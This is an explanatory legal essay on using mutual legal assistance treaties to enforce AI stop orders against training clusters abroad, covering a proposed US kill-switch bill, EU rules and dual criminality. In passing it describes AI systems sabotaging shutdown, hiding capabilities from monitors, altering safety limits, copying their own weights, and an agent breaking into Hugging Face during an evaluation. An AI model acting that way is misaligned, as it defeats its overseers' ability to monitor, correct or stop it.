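# Mutual legal assistance treaties and the enforcement of AI stop orders abroad

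## AI stop orders and how legal assistance between states works

A mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) is an agreement between states to help one another in criminal investigations and prosecutions. When one state asks for help, the other uses its own police, prosecutors and courts to obtain evidence the first cannot reach, such as foreign bank records or testimony from a witness abroad. The United States had such treaties with some 70 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty with the Russian Federation* (2018). Officials negotiated them with drug traffickers, organised crime and terrorists in mind.

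The treaties matter for AI because governments have begun to consider stop orders, which are binding orders by a government agency, rather than a court, to halt or limit the training or operation of an AI system. Companies produce large AI models in training runs, continuous computations that often last weeks or months on a cluster of linked computers. The cluster is usually in one data centre, which may well be in a different country from the agency. If it is, and the company ignores the order, the agency needs the help of the state where the data centre is. An MLAT is the standard way for one state to get coercive help from another.

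### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026, US export controls had the effect of a stop order, although the law behind them was written for another purpose. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on two models made by the AI company Anthropic after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

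Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, have proposed a legal power designed specifically for AI stop orders. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law as one reason for the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to chair their caucus, hopes to pass it in the short session before the new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

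Even as a draft it is useful, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's print of 13 July, sets out in detail what a stop order might look like. The power would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

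- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model)

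Events during red-teaming (adversarial tests in a controlled setting) or other structured testing do not trigger the bill's power. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed the incident that lay behind it: an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast noted, so the power might not have applied.

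Only large operators are covered. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must offer it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. After an incident, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of it. The listed options are to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, warn users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

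A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is considered refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the system is supposed to be off in the meantime.

Defying a stop order carries a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches of the bill. Sixty days of defiance could cost $1.2 billion. The Secretary may impose the penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must weigh factors such as culpability and good faith. The Secretary may also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can bring a civil action in a federal district court for "appropriate relief". In practice that would probably mean an injunction, a court order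 to do or stop doing something, backed by punishment for disobedience. Unlike some other proposals, the bill creates no crime, which will matter a great deal once the cluster is abroad.

As it stands, the bill probably would not let the Secretary stop a training run. Every action on its list concerns a model already in operation. The list is open-ended, since the order "may include" the listed actions, and the bill elsewhere mentions limits on the allocation of computing power, so the government could argue that training is covered. But the definitions weigh against that reading, because a model still in its first training run has no users or revenue, and the sponsors' announcement refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes wrong. The Secretary could change the definitions through the rulemaking that the bill requires every year, but a legislature that wanted to halt training would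 do better to mention training explicitly in the statute.

### A training run in another country

Suppose State A has done so, and its agency orders a company to stop a training run on a cluster in State B. This kind of training is lawful in B, and the company carries on.

A can still act at home, where it may fine the company or pursue its property. It cannot send officials to B to switch off the machines, because international law forbids a state to use its enforcement powers on foreign soil unless the other state agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave the classic statement of this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, gives the example of an officer who travels to another state and seizes evidence there without its consent, which puts the officer's own state in breach of international law. A's agency is also unlikely to succeed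 by taking its order to a judge in B, since courts do not normally enforce a foreign government's regulatory orders.

A's order may still be lawful. International lawyers separate the authority to make rules from the authority to enforce them, and the first reaches further. A state may regulate conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to the matter, for example if the company is its national or the conduct has effects on its territory. So A may be entitled to forbid the training run even if it has no right to end it by force.

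States have begun to push against this limit when seeking electronic evidence. Belgian courts, for instance, have required an American service provider to hand over data or pay penalties, with no request to the United States. Shurson defends this practice only for digital evidence, and only if the investigating state has jurisdiction to prosecute the crime and jurisdiction over the provider, and respects the other state's sovereignty and the fundamental rights of the person whose data it wants. Even this fairly permissive view would give A no authority over a running cluster, because A wants to stop physical machines rather than obtain a copy of their logs. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to reflect some such limit, since it allows the department to investigate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law".

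A therefore has to ask B.

### What the treaties replaced

The older way to request evidence from abroad was the letter rogatory, a formal written request from a court where a case is pending to a court in another country for certain evidence or testimony. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties with the European Union* (2008) records the State Department's advice that the process could often take a year or more and that, without an international agreement, the foreign judge was free to decline. Bank and business secrecy laws could limit the help. In some countries it was available only for cases already before a court, which excluded preliminary, administrative and grand jury investigations, when prosecutors often need foreign evidence to decide whether to bring charges.

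MLATs address these problems. They make assistance an obligation rather than a favour when a request meets the treaty's conditions, and they cover investigations as well as trials. Some also deal with secrecy. For example, the treaty between the United States and Russia bars either side from refusing a request on grounds of bank secrecy. MLATs also move correspondence from courts and embassies to a central authority in each state, usually an office in the justice ministry, which may write directly to its counterpart.

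American mutual legal assistance treaties are much alike. When the Senate considered nineteen of them together, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties with Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Czech Republic, Estonia* (1998) described a common format of about twenty articles, in much the same order and often in the same words. One can therefore follow a typical request without choosing a particular pair of countries. Private litigants still use letters rogatory, as do governments that have no treaty with the state they are asking.

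### The path of a request

An investigator or prosecutor in State A drafts the request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022) lists what the draft typically has to contain: the authority conducting the case, the offence with the text of the law and the penalty, the facts alleged to amount to the offence, and the purpose of the help, including its connection to the offence. A request for a search must also describe precisely the place to be searched and the items to be seized. An agency with a stop order can easily supply most of this, because it knows the company, the address of the data centre and what has happened. But it has no offence to name under a statute like the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't create one, and a purely regulatory matter generally falls outside these treaties.

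The draft then goes to A's central authority, which in the United States is the Office of International Affairs in the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The requesting side's central authority decides the form, content, number and priority of requests, according to the official analysis of the 1996 treaty with Antigua and Barbuda, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed in its 1998 report. A's regulator would thus have to persuade its own justice ministry before it could ask B for anything. A normally makes the request in writing, in B's language unless the two sides agree otherwise. In an emergency, A may make it orally and confirm it in writing, usually within ten days.

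B's central authority reviews the request. When the US central authority receives one, it checks whether the request complies with the treaty, whether it contains enough information to identify and locate what the requesting state wants, whether any ground for refusal applies, and whether the facts meet the legal standard for the particular measure. If something is missing, the authority may ask A for more information, which adds delay while A prepares its answer.

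A request that passes goes to somebody who can carry it out. The central authority may do the work itself or hand it to a prosecutor or a law enforcement agency, and where the measure is coercive a court generally has to approve it. Here B uses its own powers under its own law. A's stop order has no force in this proceeding. It is at most a fact in the file, part of the explanation of why A is asking. What B's court looks at is whether the request satisfies the test that B's law sets for the measure, and that test becomes stricter as the measure becomes more intrusive. The figures in the U.S. Department of Justice guidance show the gradation for requests that reach the United States:

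| Help requested | Legal step in the United States | What the request must show |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary interview or voluntary production of evidence | Request from the central authority | Relevance |
| Bank and business records, compelled testimony | Subpoena approved by a court | Relevance |
| Subscriber details and traffic records of electronic accounts | Court order | Relevance and materiality to the criminal investigation, on specific facts |
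| Content of electronic communications, search and seizure of items | Search warrant from a court | Probable cause, and a crime in both countries |

If State B had the same rules, A's prosecutors could get the data centre's billing records fairly easily, by showing that the records bear on a criminal investigation. To have the building searched and servers seized, they would need probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime and that evidence of it was in the building. The company's conduct would also have to be a crime under B's law, and in the example it is lawful there.

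Once the work is done, B's central authority sends the results back to A's. B may set conditions on confidentiality and on how A uses the material. B also pays most of the costs, with exceptions such as translation, expert witnesses and witness travel. This rule keeps a reluctant state from charging A a large sum instead of openly refusing the request.

### What a state can ask for

The forms of help vary little from treaty to treaty. Between them, the Justice Department's guidance and the summary by the Congressional Research Service give this list:

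- documents, business records and government records
- electronic evidence, including the content of communications
- testimony and statements, in some cases by video link
- the location or identification of people and things
- the service of legal documents
- searches and seizures
- the transfer of prisoners who agree to testify
- the tracing, freezing and confiscation of the proceeds of crime and of its instrumentalities, the property used to commit it

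Nearly all of this assistance helps A find out what happened and prove it in its courts. The last item takes property out of somebody's control, and seizing computers could do the same, whatever the purpose of the seizure. No item on the list is an order to a company to stop what it is doing. But the treaties tend to leave the list open. The list in the treaty with Russia ends with any other assistance that the requested state's laws do not prohibit, and the negotiators of the treaty with Antigua and Barbuda chose the word "include" to signal that their list was not exhaustive. It is debatable how much such a clause covers, since it was written for a treaty whose other provisions concern evidence and assets.

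State A's request must therefore meet several conditions before anyone in State B can act on the cluster. It must concern a criminal matter, but A may have only a regulator's order and a civil penalty. Some treaties require the company's conduct to be a crime in both states for most kinds of help, while others require this only for the most intrusive kinds. B must also have no ground for refusing. Treaties commonly let a state refuse a request that would harm its security or similar essential interests, and a government that hosts a large AI cluster might well invoke this ground. B's law must give its authorities the power to do what A wants. Finally, B must act while the training run is still going, although the procedure can take months.

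## Whether a regulator's order counts as a criminal matter

The treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States shows how narrow the usual scope is. It obliges the two countries to help each other in "proceedings". The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instrument as contemplated by Article 3 (2) of the Agreement* (2009), which prints the treaty with the amendments signed in 2004, defines these as proceedings related to criminal matters. They include any step in investigating or prosecuting a crime, the freezing or forfeiture of its proceeds and instrumentalities, and fines "related to a criminal prosecution". A stop order does not fit this definition, and neither does a civil penalty of any size. The $20 million a day in the AI Kill Switch Act would therefore not bring a case within the treaty.

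In practice, regulation and crime are hard to separate. A securities regulator looking into suspicious trades may not know for months whether it has found a fraud or a mistake, and if it can't get foreign bank records in the meantime, it may never find out. States have therefore let some regulators request help under their treaties. The agreement between the European Union and the United States covers agencies whose cases may end up with a prosecutor. European states go further among themselves and help with some cases that will never reach a prosecutor, as long as the right kind of court can hear the appeal.

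### Agencies that can send a case to prosecutors

The EU and the United States signed their mutual legal assistance agreement in June 2003, and it has been in force since 1 February 2010, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Mutual Legal Assistance*. It adds to the treaties that the United States already had with most EU members and serves as a partial treaty with the others. Article 8 of the *Agreement on mutual legal assistance* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2003) requires a state to help a "national administrative authority" that is investigating conduct with a view to prosecution or to referring the case to prosecutors for criminal charges. The authority must be acting under its own specific power to conduct such an investigation. Other administrative authorities in the same position may get help, but the requested state doesn't have to provide it. Help isn't available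 under the article if the authority expects neither prosecution nor referral.

The Council of the European Union's *Handbook on the practical application of the EU-U.S. Mutual Legal Assistance* (2011) gives the fullest explanation. The Council's presidency wrote this draft for practitioners with the US delegation. It is not authoritative, but it shows how both sides understood the agreement. An agency qualifies for assistance only if it can investigate crimes itself or refer them to prosecutors. The American examples are the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Internal Revenue Service. In Europe, many banking supervisors would qualify.

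An agency with the power to refer a case for prosecution must also have a referral in mind when it requests assistance. If it doesn't, the handbook treats the matter as "purely regulatory in nature" and assistance is unavailable. According to the State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement with the European Union* (2006), the duty to help holds even if the agency is also pursuing other sanctions, and even if it eventually decides not to refer the case. A regulator can therefore prepare a civil penalty and a possible referral at the same time. It only has to regard prosecution as a real possibility, and the requested state will usually have to take its word for that.

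In the United States, the word "national" means federal, so an agency of California or New York could ask for help under Article 8 but could not insist on it. The handbook's example is a state insurance regulator with power to refer cases to prosecutors. The same limit would apply to a stop order made under a US state's AI law.

Requests normally pass between the central authorities, although these may agree to let particular agencies write to each other directly. The negotiators thought the Securities and Exchange Commission might one day have such a channel. Some treaties, including those with France and Sweden, had already provided for regulators before 2003. The Council of the European Union's *Review of the 2010 EU-US MLA Agreement* (2016) found that agencies had used Article 8 successfully and that nobody had reported significant problems. The number of such requests must be small,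 though, since the United States sent EU members fewer than 400 requests of all kinds in 2014.

### Administrative offences in Europe

Many European countries leave minor offences to administrative authorities. In Germany, for instance, an agency can fine a driver or a company for a regulatory offence. If the offender objects, a local court hears the case under rules close to those of a criminal trial. If mutual legal assistance covered only crimes in the strict sense, Germany's neighbours could not help the agency or the court.

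Article 3 of the EU's 2000 Convention on Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters solves the problem by extending assistance to proceedings brought by administrative authorities. The act must be punishable in the requesting or requested state as an infringement of "the rules of law", and the authority's decision must be able to lead to proceedings before a "court having jurisdiction in particular in criminal matters". No prosecutor ever has to be involved. The article also covers infringements for which a company is liable, which is essential in AI cases because the offender would almost always be a company.

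Other European instruments use nearly the same formula, but they don't all create a duty:

| Instrument | Who uses it | Is there a duty to help? |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 EU Convention, Article 3 | EU members, now mainly in dealings with Denmark and Ireland | Yes |
| European Investigation Order, which largely replaced the convention in 2017 | All other EU members among themselves | Yes, once a judge or prosecutor in the requesting state has approved the agency's order |
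| Second Additional Protocol (2001) to the 1959 European Convention, Article 1 | States that have ratified the protocol, including a few outside Europe | No, assistance "may" be given |
| Crime (International Co-operation) Act 2003 | The United Kingdom, when another country asks it for evidence | No, the Act gives ministers a power |

Requests for mutual legal assistance can be refused on certain grounds. Britain's Crime (International Co-operation) Act 2003 lets the authorities obtain evidence for foreign administrative proceedings, for an investigation into an act punishable in such proceedings, or for a court appeal against a decision made in them. As enacted, the Act defined administrative proceedings by reference to Article 3 of the EU's 2000 Convention on Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters. The authorities must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence,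 which can be an administrative one, and that an investigation or proceedings are under way in the other country.

Britain's departure from the EU changed the legal basis for assistance between Britain and EU members. Keith and Oehmichen explain in *Mutual legal assistance (MLA) under the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* that since 2021 this assistance has rested mainly on the 1959 Convention and its protocols. For administrative offences, assistance now seems to be optional where it used to be mandatory. However, British prosecutors may now send requests in administrative proceedings straight to the competent authority in an EU country. The new agreement exempts some petty and regulatory offences, such as failing to wear a seat belt, from its time limits, so the European rule clearly covers even very minor offences. A request about a seat belt might still fail, because the agreement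 also requires requests to be necessary and proportionate.

The phrase about the court is the difficult one. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in 2013 in *Baláž*, a case about an Austrian fine on a Czech lorry driver who had ignored a weight restriction. The case concerned a different EU law, on collecting fines across borders, that used the same words. The Court of Justice held that the appeal must go to a court whose procedure has the essential features of criminal procedure, whatever that court is called, but that it need not be a purely criminal court.

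### State A's request under each rule

Suppose State A's statute follows the AI Kill Switch Act, except that it clearly covers training. The company has defied a stop order, and State A's agency wants evidence from State B.

If the treaty between A and B contains a clause like Article 8, the agency's request fails. The U.S. House of Representatives bill provides only for civil action, so the agency cannot honestly say that it contemplates prosecution. It makes no difference how dangerous the system is, because the Article 8 test depends on the possible legal consequences of the conduct and has no exception for serious harm.

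Under the European rule the agency has a better case. It is an administrative authority, it has brought proceedings for a penalty, and A's law punishes defiance of the order. The outcome then depends on how A handles appeals. If A, like Germany, sends objections to fines to a judge who applies something like criminal procedure, the request is probably within scope. If A sends them to an administrative court that only checks whether the agency acted lawfully, the request probably isn't. The American bill would fail this test even if the United States belonged to the 1959 Convention, which it doesn't. The appeals court in Washington that would review a stop order does hear criminal appeals, but it would treat the order as an administrative decision, and *Baláž* suggests that the procedure is decisive.

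Under this rule, two countries could make identical stop orders with identical penalties, yet only one would get help, because their courts are organised differently. The rule makes sense for traffic fines, since it separates punishment with proper judicial safeguards from ordinary administration, but nobody designed it to identify the most important regulatory cases. A European legislature may be able to give its regulator access to these instruments fairly easily, without creating a new crime, by sending appeals against penalties for defying a stop order to a criminal court.

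Both rules also raise a timing problem, because each depends on conduct that the law punishes. When an agency first orders a company to stop, the company may have done nothing punishable, especially if the order responds to unexpected behaviour by the AI system. In that case, there is no infringement to investigate until the company disobeys. The request then concerns that infringement, and the evidence the agency can expect from B would show that the training run continued past the deadline.

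Under the treaty between Britain and the United States, each side must consult the other government before enforcing a compulsory measure that requires a person in the other's territory to act, such as an order to hand over documents held there. If the talks fail, it must give written notice and wait until 21 days have passed since the notice and at least 60 days since the request for consultations. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, this rule applies only to matters "for which assistance could be granted" under the treaty. A purely regulatory stop order is not such a matter, so an agency that gets no help from the treaty also seems not to have to consult or wait, which is a small advantage.

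### Lying to the agency

A company that resists a stop order may commit other offences in the process. Under general federal law, for instance, knowingly making a false statement to an agency on a material point carries up to five years in prison, as does perjury. Falsifying or destroying records to obstruct an agency's investigation carries up to twenty years.

Under the bill, such offences could arise when the company confirms that it has carried out the order. They could also arise when the Secretary uses the bill's powers to take testimony under oath or subpoena documents. If a manager certifies that the system is off while the cluster is still running, the false certification is probably a crime, although running the cluster is not.

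That would make the treaty available, but the agency might not be able to use it. Article 8 requires a specific power to investigate with a view to prosecution or referral, which the bill does not expressly give. The agency could argue that any federal body may report a suspected crime to the Justice Department, and that this is a referral in the ordinary sense, but the word "specific" makes that argument doubtful. The agency would be safer telling prosecutors what it knows and letting them open their own investigation. They could then make an ordinary request under the treaty, and Article 8 would not apply.

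Prosecutors could ask B for evidence that the certificate was false. The data centre's power records, job logs and payments would be relevant because they show whether the machines were running on the day in question. A demand for the model's weights or the company's research plans would be harder to justify. One reason EU members refused American requests, according to the Council of the European Union review, was that the United States had not shown a connection between the evidence and the alleged crime. That objection would be stronger against a request to halt the cluster, because stopping the machines would not help prove that somebody lied about them.

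A false statement is therefore useful for obtaining evidence, but the company can avoid making one. A cautious company would tell the agency openly that it considers the order unlawful and intends to continue. It would also preserve its records, answer every question truthfully and commit no related offence, which would make its open defiance the hardest kind to bring within the treaty.

### The European Commission and the AI Act

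Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that resembles a stop order. The Commission may "request" that a provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, meet its obligations under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

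Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations for these models began. The delay the Commission proposed in late 2025 was mainly for the separate rules on high-risk AI systems. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the obligations. Like the American bill, Article 93 does not apply well to training. Its strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market, although a demand to reduce a risk might sometimes affect how the provider continues to develop the model.

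If the cluster is in an EU country, the Commission does not need a treaty, because the Act applies there directly and national authorities must enforce the Commission's fines. The question arises when the cluster is elsewhere, such as in the United States.

The Commission could not send a request to the United States under the EU–US agreement. The Union is a party to the agreement, but Article 3 confines it to assistance "between the States concerned", and requests go through the member states' central authorities. The Commission is also not a "national" authority. The requested state may choose to help "other" authorities as well. The text doesn't define these, so the Commission could arguably be one, but the State Department's analysis, in the U.S. Senate document, interprets the term as state or local authorities. Even on the wider reading, the Commission would need to be contemplating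 prosecution or a criminal referral. It cannot prosecute anyone, and the Act does not make it a crime for a provider to ignore a measure under Article 93.

The European rule on administrative offences doesn't help either, because only states are parties to the 1959 Convention and its protocols, and the EU is not a party. The Commission's fines also fall outside the rule because a provider challenges them before the EU's own courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine but don't try criminal cases.

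Even if a fine counts as criminal under human rights law, other states haven't necessarily agreed to gather evidence for it. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a large Italian competition fine as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, because the fine was meant to punish and deter. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover surely has the same aim, so there is a respectable argument that it is criminal too. But the court was deciding what protection a company deserves, and a broad meaning of "criminal" serves that purpose. The EU's own competition regulation states that the Commission's fines under it are not of a criminal law nature. Even if the argument succeeded, the Commission would have no channel through which to request the evidence.

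A prosecutor in a member state could request evidence for their own criminal investigation, for example into fraud by the same provider. The Commission could then see that evidence only if the rules on later use allow it.

### What a regulator may do with the evidence

Under many older treaties, a state that received evidence for one case had to ask permission before using it in another. Article 9 of the EU–US agreement relaxes this. The requesting state may use what it receives:

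- in any of its criminal investigations and proceedings
- to prevent "an immediate and serious threat to its public security"
- in civil or administrative proceedings directly related to a criminal case, or to an investigation for which a regulator received help under Article 8
- for any other purpose once the evidence has become public in proceedings for which the other state sent it, or through one of the uses above
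- for anything else, if the requested state consents beforehand

The third use is the most valuable to a regulator. Suppose A's agency does have the power to make criminal referrals, asks for the data centre's records in good faith, and then finds that it can't prove a crime. According to the Council of the European Union handbook, the agency may still use the records in a civil or regulatory case, since making it ask again would be wasteful. If it never seriously considered a referral, however, it did not ask in good faith and was not entitled to the evidence, and B would have reason to distrust its next request. Under the same use, A's agency could rely on evidence from a false-statement investigation when it seeks a penalty for defying the order, provided that the two proceedings are directly related. They normally would be, since the lie was about compliance with that order.

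The public security exception could matter more in an emergency. Say that B has sent A's prosecutors a company's server logs for a fraud case, and the logs show an AI system copying its own weights to outside computers. The exception would let A use the logs to issue a stop order, warn network operators or cut the system off from users in A without asking B first.

The scope of this exception is uncertain. The threat must be immediate and serious, and it must be to A's own public security. The handbook's example is evidence that a terrorist attack or other national security threat is about to occur. A system that is already attacking computer networks would probably meet that standard. It would be much harder to argue that a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months does, even if the eventual harm could be greater. The exception also covers only evidence that A already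 has. It doesn't entitle A to request evidence for this purpose or require B to do anything about the cluster.

Almost all the restrictions end once the evidence is public. If prosecutors present the records in open court, A's regulator may use them for any purpose, and presumably regulators elsewhere may too. According to the handbook, the negotiators included this rule because American law cannot prevent further use of public evidence. If the evidence is not public, a national prosecutor would probably need American consent to pass it to the European Commission, because the agreement refers to the requesting state's own proceedings, and a Commission case under the AI Act is not one of them.

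Some treaties are more liberal. The United States has an arrangement with fifteen EU members, including France, Poland and Sweden, under which no limit on the use of evidence applies unless the requested state invokes one when it hands the evidence over. Even then, the uses permitted by Article 9 remain available unless that state has imposed stricter conditions instead of refusing the request.

Those conditions give B a good deal of control. Article 9 allows B to attach further conditions where it could not otherwise comply with a particular request, and to ask afterwards how A used the material. B may not impose a general restriction merely because A's data protection law differs from its own. But if B was willing to assist a fraud investigation and had strong reasons to protect its AI industry, it might offer the logs only if A agreed not to use them to support a stop order.

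## The requirement that the act be a crime in both countries

Suppose State A's legislature goes further than the American bill and makes it a crime to defy a stop order. A's prosecutors can then open an ordinary criminal case and send State B a request that the treaty covers. The request may still fail for lack of dual criminality, which requires that the conduct behind a request be a crime in both states. The company is training a model in B, where that is legal.

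Dual criminality comes from extradition law, where it reflects the principle that a state should not lock somebody up for another government over something its own law permits. The case for it is weaker when the other government only wants evidence. Falkiewicz (2017), in *The Double Criminality Requirement in the Area of Freedom, Security and Justice*, points out that nobody knows in advance whether the evidence will incriminate or clear the suspect. But a search is still an intrusion, and it often affects someone who is not a suspect, such as the owner of a data centre.

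### What different treaties require

People often assume that every mutual legal assistance treaty contains this condition. The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, for example, describes the treaty between the United States and Switzerland as requiring that the activity be a crime in both countries. In fact that treaty imposes the condition only for compulsory measures, such as lifting bank secrecy or forcing a witness to testify. Other texts vary widely:

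| Text | When must the conduct be a crime in both states? |
|---|---|
| 1959 European Convention | Not in general, but a state may reserve the right to insist on it for searches and seizures |
| The same convention, under the reservations of Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary and Lithuania | For all assistance |
| United States–Switzerland treaty (1973) | For compulsory measures; the offence must also be on an annexed list, or be serious enough in the requested state's view |
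| United States–Antigua and Barbuda treaty (1996) | Not in general, but the requested state may insist on it for searches, seizures and confiscation |
| European Investigation Order | The requested state may refuse if the conduct is not a crime there, except for listed offences and non-coercive measures |

States require dual criminality most often for searches. Falkiewicz lists eighteen countries, all EU members at the time, that had made the reservation on searches and seizures under the 1959 Convention. States can also turn an optional ground for refusal into a compulsory one. When the EU allowed its members to refuse arrest warrants for lack of dual criminality, sixteen of them made refusal mandatory in their own law.

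The European Investigation Order has the most detailed rules. If A and B were both EU members, B could not cite dual criminality to refuse to hear the data centre's manager as a witness, hand over information its authorities already held, identify the subscriber behind an IP address, or take any other non-coercive measure. Each country decides what counts as coercive, and Falkiewicz finds the directive's guidance on this imprecise. A search of the data centre would surely count.

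B also cannot check dual criminality for 32 categories of offence if A's law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years. Defying an AI stop order isn't one of them. The nearest categories are computer-related crime and sabotage, but a company that openly keeps training a model on its own computers commits neither in any ordinary sense. A's prosecutors might still be tempted to choose one of them, since the state issuing the investigation order picks the category. Under an earlier EU instrument, Germany worried about vague categories and reserved the right to check dual criminality for both, among others. No member state made such a reservation for the European Investigation Order.

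A separate ground for refusal may be a bigger problem for A. B may refuse if the alleged offence took place outside A and at least partly in B, and the conduct is not an offence in B. The exceptions for listed offences and non-coercive measures do not apply here, so B could decline even to interview the manager. A would have to argue that the company committed the offence at its headquarters in A, where its directors decided to ignore the order. That argument is fairly strong if the headquarters is in A and the statute punishes directors for failing to give the necessary instructions, but weak if the statute punishes the company for continuing to run the machines. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2026), which would revise the European Investigation Order, leaves all of these rules in place.

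A might also want live data, such as a continuous record of the cluster's power consumption. Under the consolidated directive (European Union, 2022), B may refuse to gather evidence continuously and in real time if its law would not authorise this in a similar domestic case. B's police would probably have no power to monitor a lawful training run at home, so this request could fail too.

### How the test works

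Where dual criminality applies, the requested state compares conduct rather than the names of offences. If A calls something wire fraud and B calls it swindling, the condition is met as long as B would punish the same deception. In a case about American insider trading, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court said that the two laws need not treat the offence from the same legal angle, as long as the facts in the request are punishable under each.

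Lawyers disagree about how closely the requested state should check that the act is a crime in both countries. They distinguish an assessment "in the abstract" from one "in the concrete", but don't agree on what the terms mean. Some take a concrete assessment to mean comparing the legal elements of the two offences. Others would also consider whether this particular suspect could be convicted in the requested state, taking into account defences such as insanity and self-defence. Falkiewicz prefers the abstract assessment for evidence requests, partly because early in an investigation the police may not know who the suspect is, and so can't judge whether that person was sane.

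Comparing conduct is not enough for offences that protect the state. B's bribery law, for example, may cover only B's own officers, so bribing a customs officer in A would not be a crime under it. If the requirement were applied literally, the two countries could never help each other with bribery, perjury or tax fraud. The usual solution is to transpose the facts, which means imagining that the events took place in the requested state, here B, and replacing foreign institutions with domestic ones. A's customs officer is treated as B's, and the bribe then counts as a crime under B's law. The International Association of Penal Law recommended this method for extradition in 1999. Germany's statute on international legal assistance also includes it.

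Transposing the facts to the requested country doesn't guarantee a matching crime. In 2018 Spain sought the surrender of the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont from Germany for rebellion. Muñoz de Morales Romero (2018), in *Dual Criminality under Review*, describes how the German court imagined the same events in Germany but applied German law to them without adjustment. It found no equivalent crime because German case law requires violence intense enough to make the state capitulate.

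### A stop order moved to State B

B permits the company to train the model, so A's prosecutors have to describe its conduct as defying a public authority. Most countries punish some kinds of defiance, such as breaking a court order or driving while disqualified. But these offences generally protect the country's own authorities, and B's criminal code is unlikely to cover ignoring an agency in A.

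Transposition helps only if B's court transposes the order along with the other facts, imagining that an agency in B had told the company to stop and that the company had refused. B's law would then have to treat the refusal as a crime rather than as grounds for a regulatory fine. If B has no law on AI stop orders, however, the imagined order would presumably have no legal basis, and in many countries ignoring an order that no law authorises is not a crime.

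The false certificate from the previous section raises fewer problems. B's law on false statements may also protect only B's agencies, but nearly every country punishes some lies to officials. A court can treat the certificate as if it had been given to its own regulator, without deciding whether AI training should be restricted.

### The *Grundza* judgment

In *Grundza* (C-289/15), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a court can treat another country's official order as if its own country had issued it. On 12 February 2014 the Czech municipality of Přerov temporarily banned Jozef Grundza, a Slovak national, from driving, and he broke the ban. In October a Czech court gave him a combined sentence of fifteen months in prison for burglary and for obstructing the implementation of an official decision. The judgment went to a court in Prešov, Slovakia, so that he could serve the sentence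 there under a 2008 EU law on the transfer of prisoners.

That law allows a state to require that the acts also be an offence under its own law, "whatever its constituent elements or however it is described". Slovakia had adopted the requirement. Its criminal code made it an offence to thwart an official decision, but the court in Prešov understood this to cover only decisions by Slovak authorities that were enforceable in Slovakia. The decision Grundza had thwarted came from a Czech municipality, so on a strict reading his act was not an offence under Slovak law. The Prešov court asked the Court of Justice whether his specific act had to be an offence in Slovakia, or whether it was enough that acts of this type were generally an offence there.

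The Court of Justice ruled on 11 January 2017 that the act met the requirement of being a crime in both countries. It declined to choose between the abstract and the concrete approach, because the EU law mentions neither and the terms have no settled meaning. It relied on the wording, context and purpose of the law, according to the European Judicial Network's summary of the judgment.

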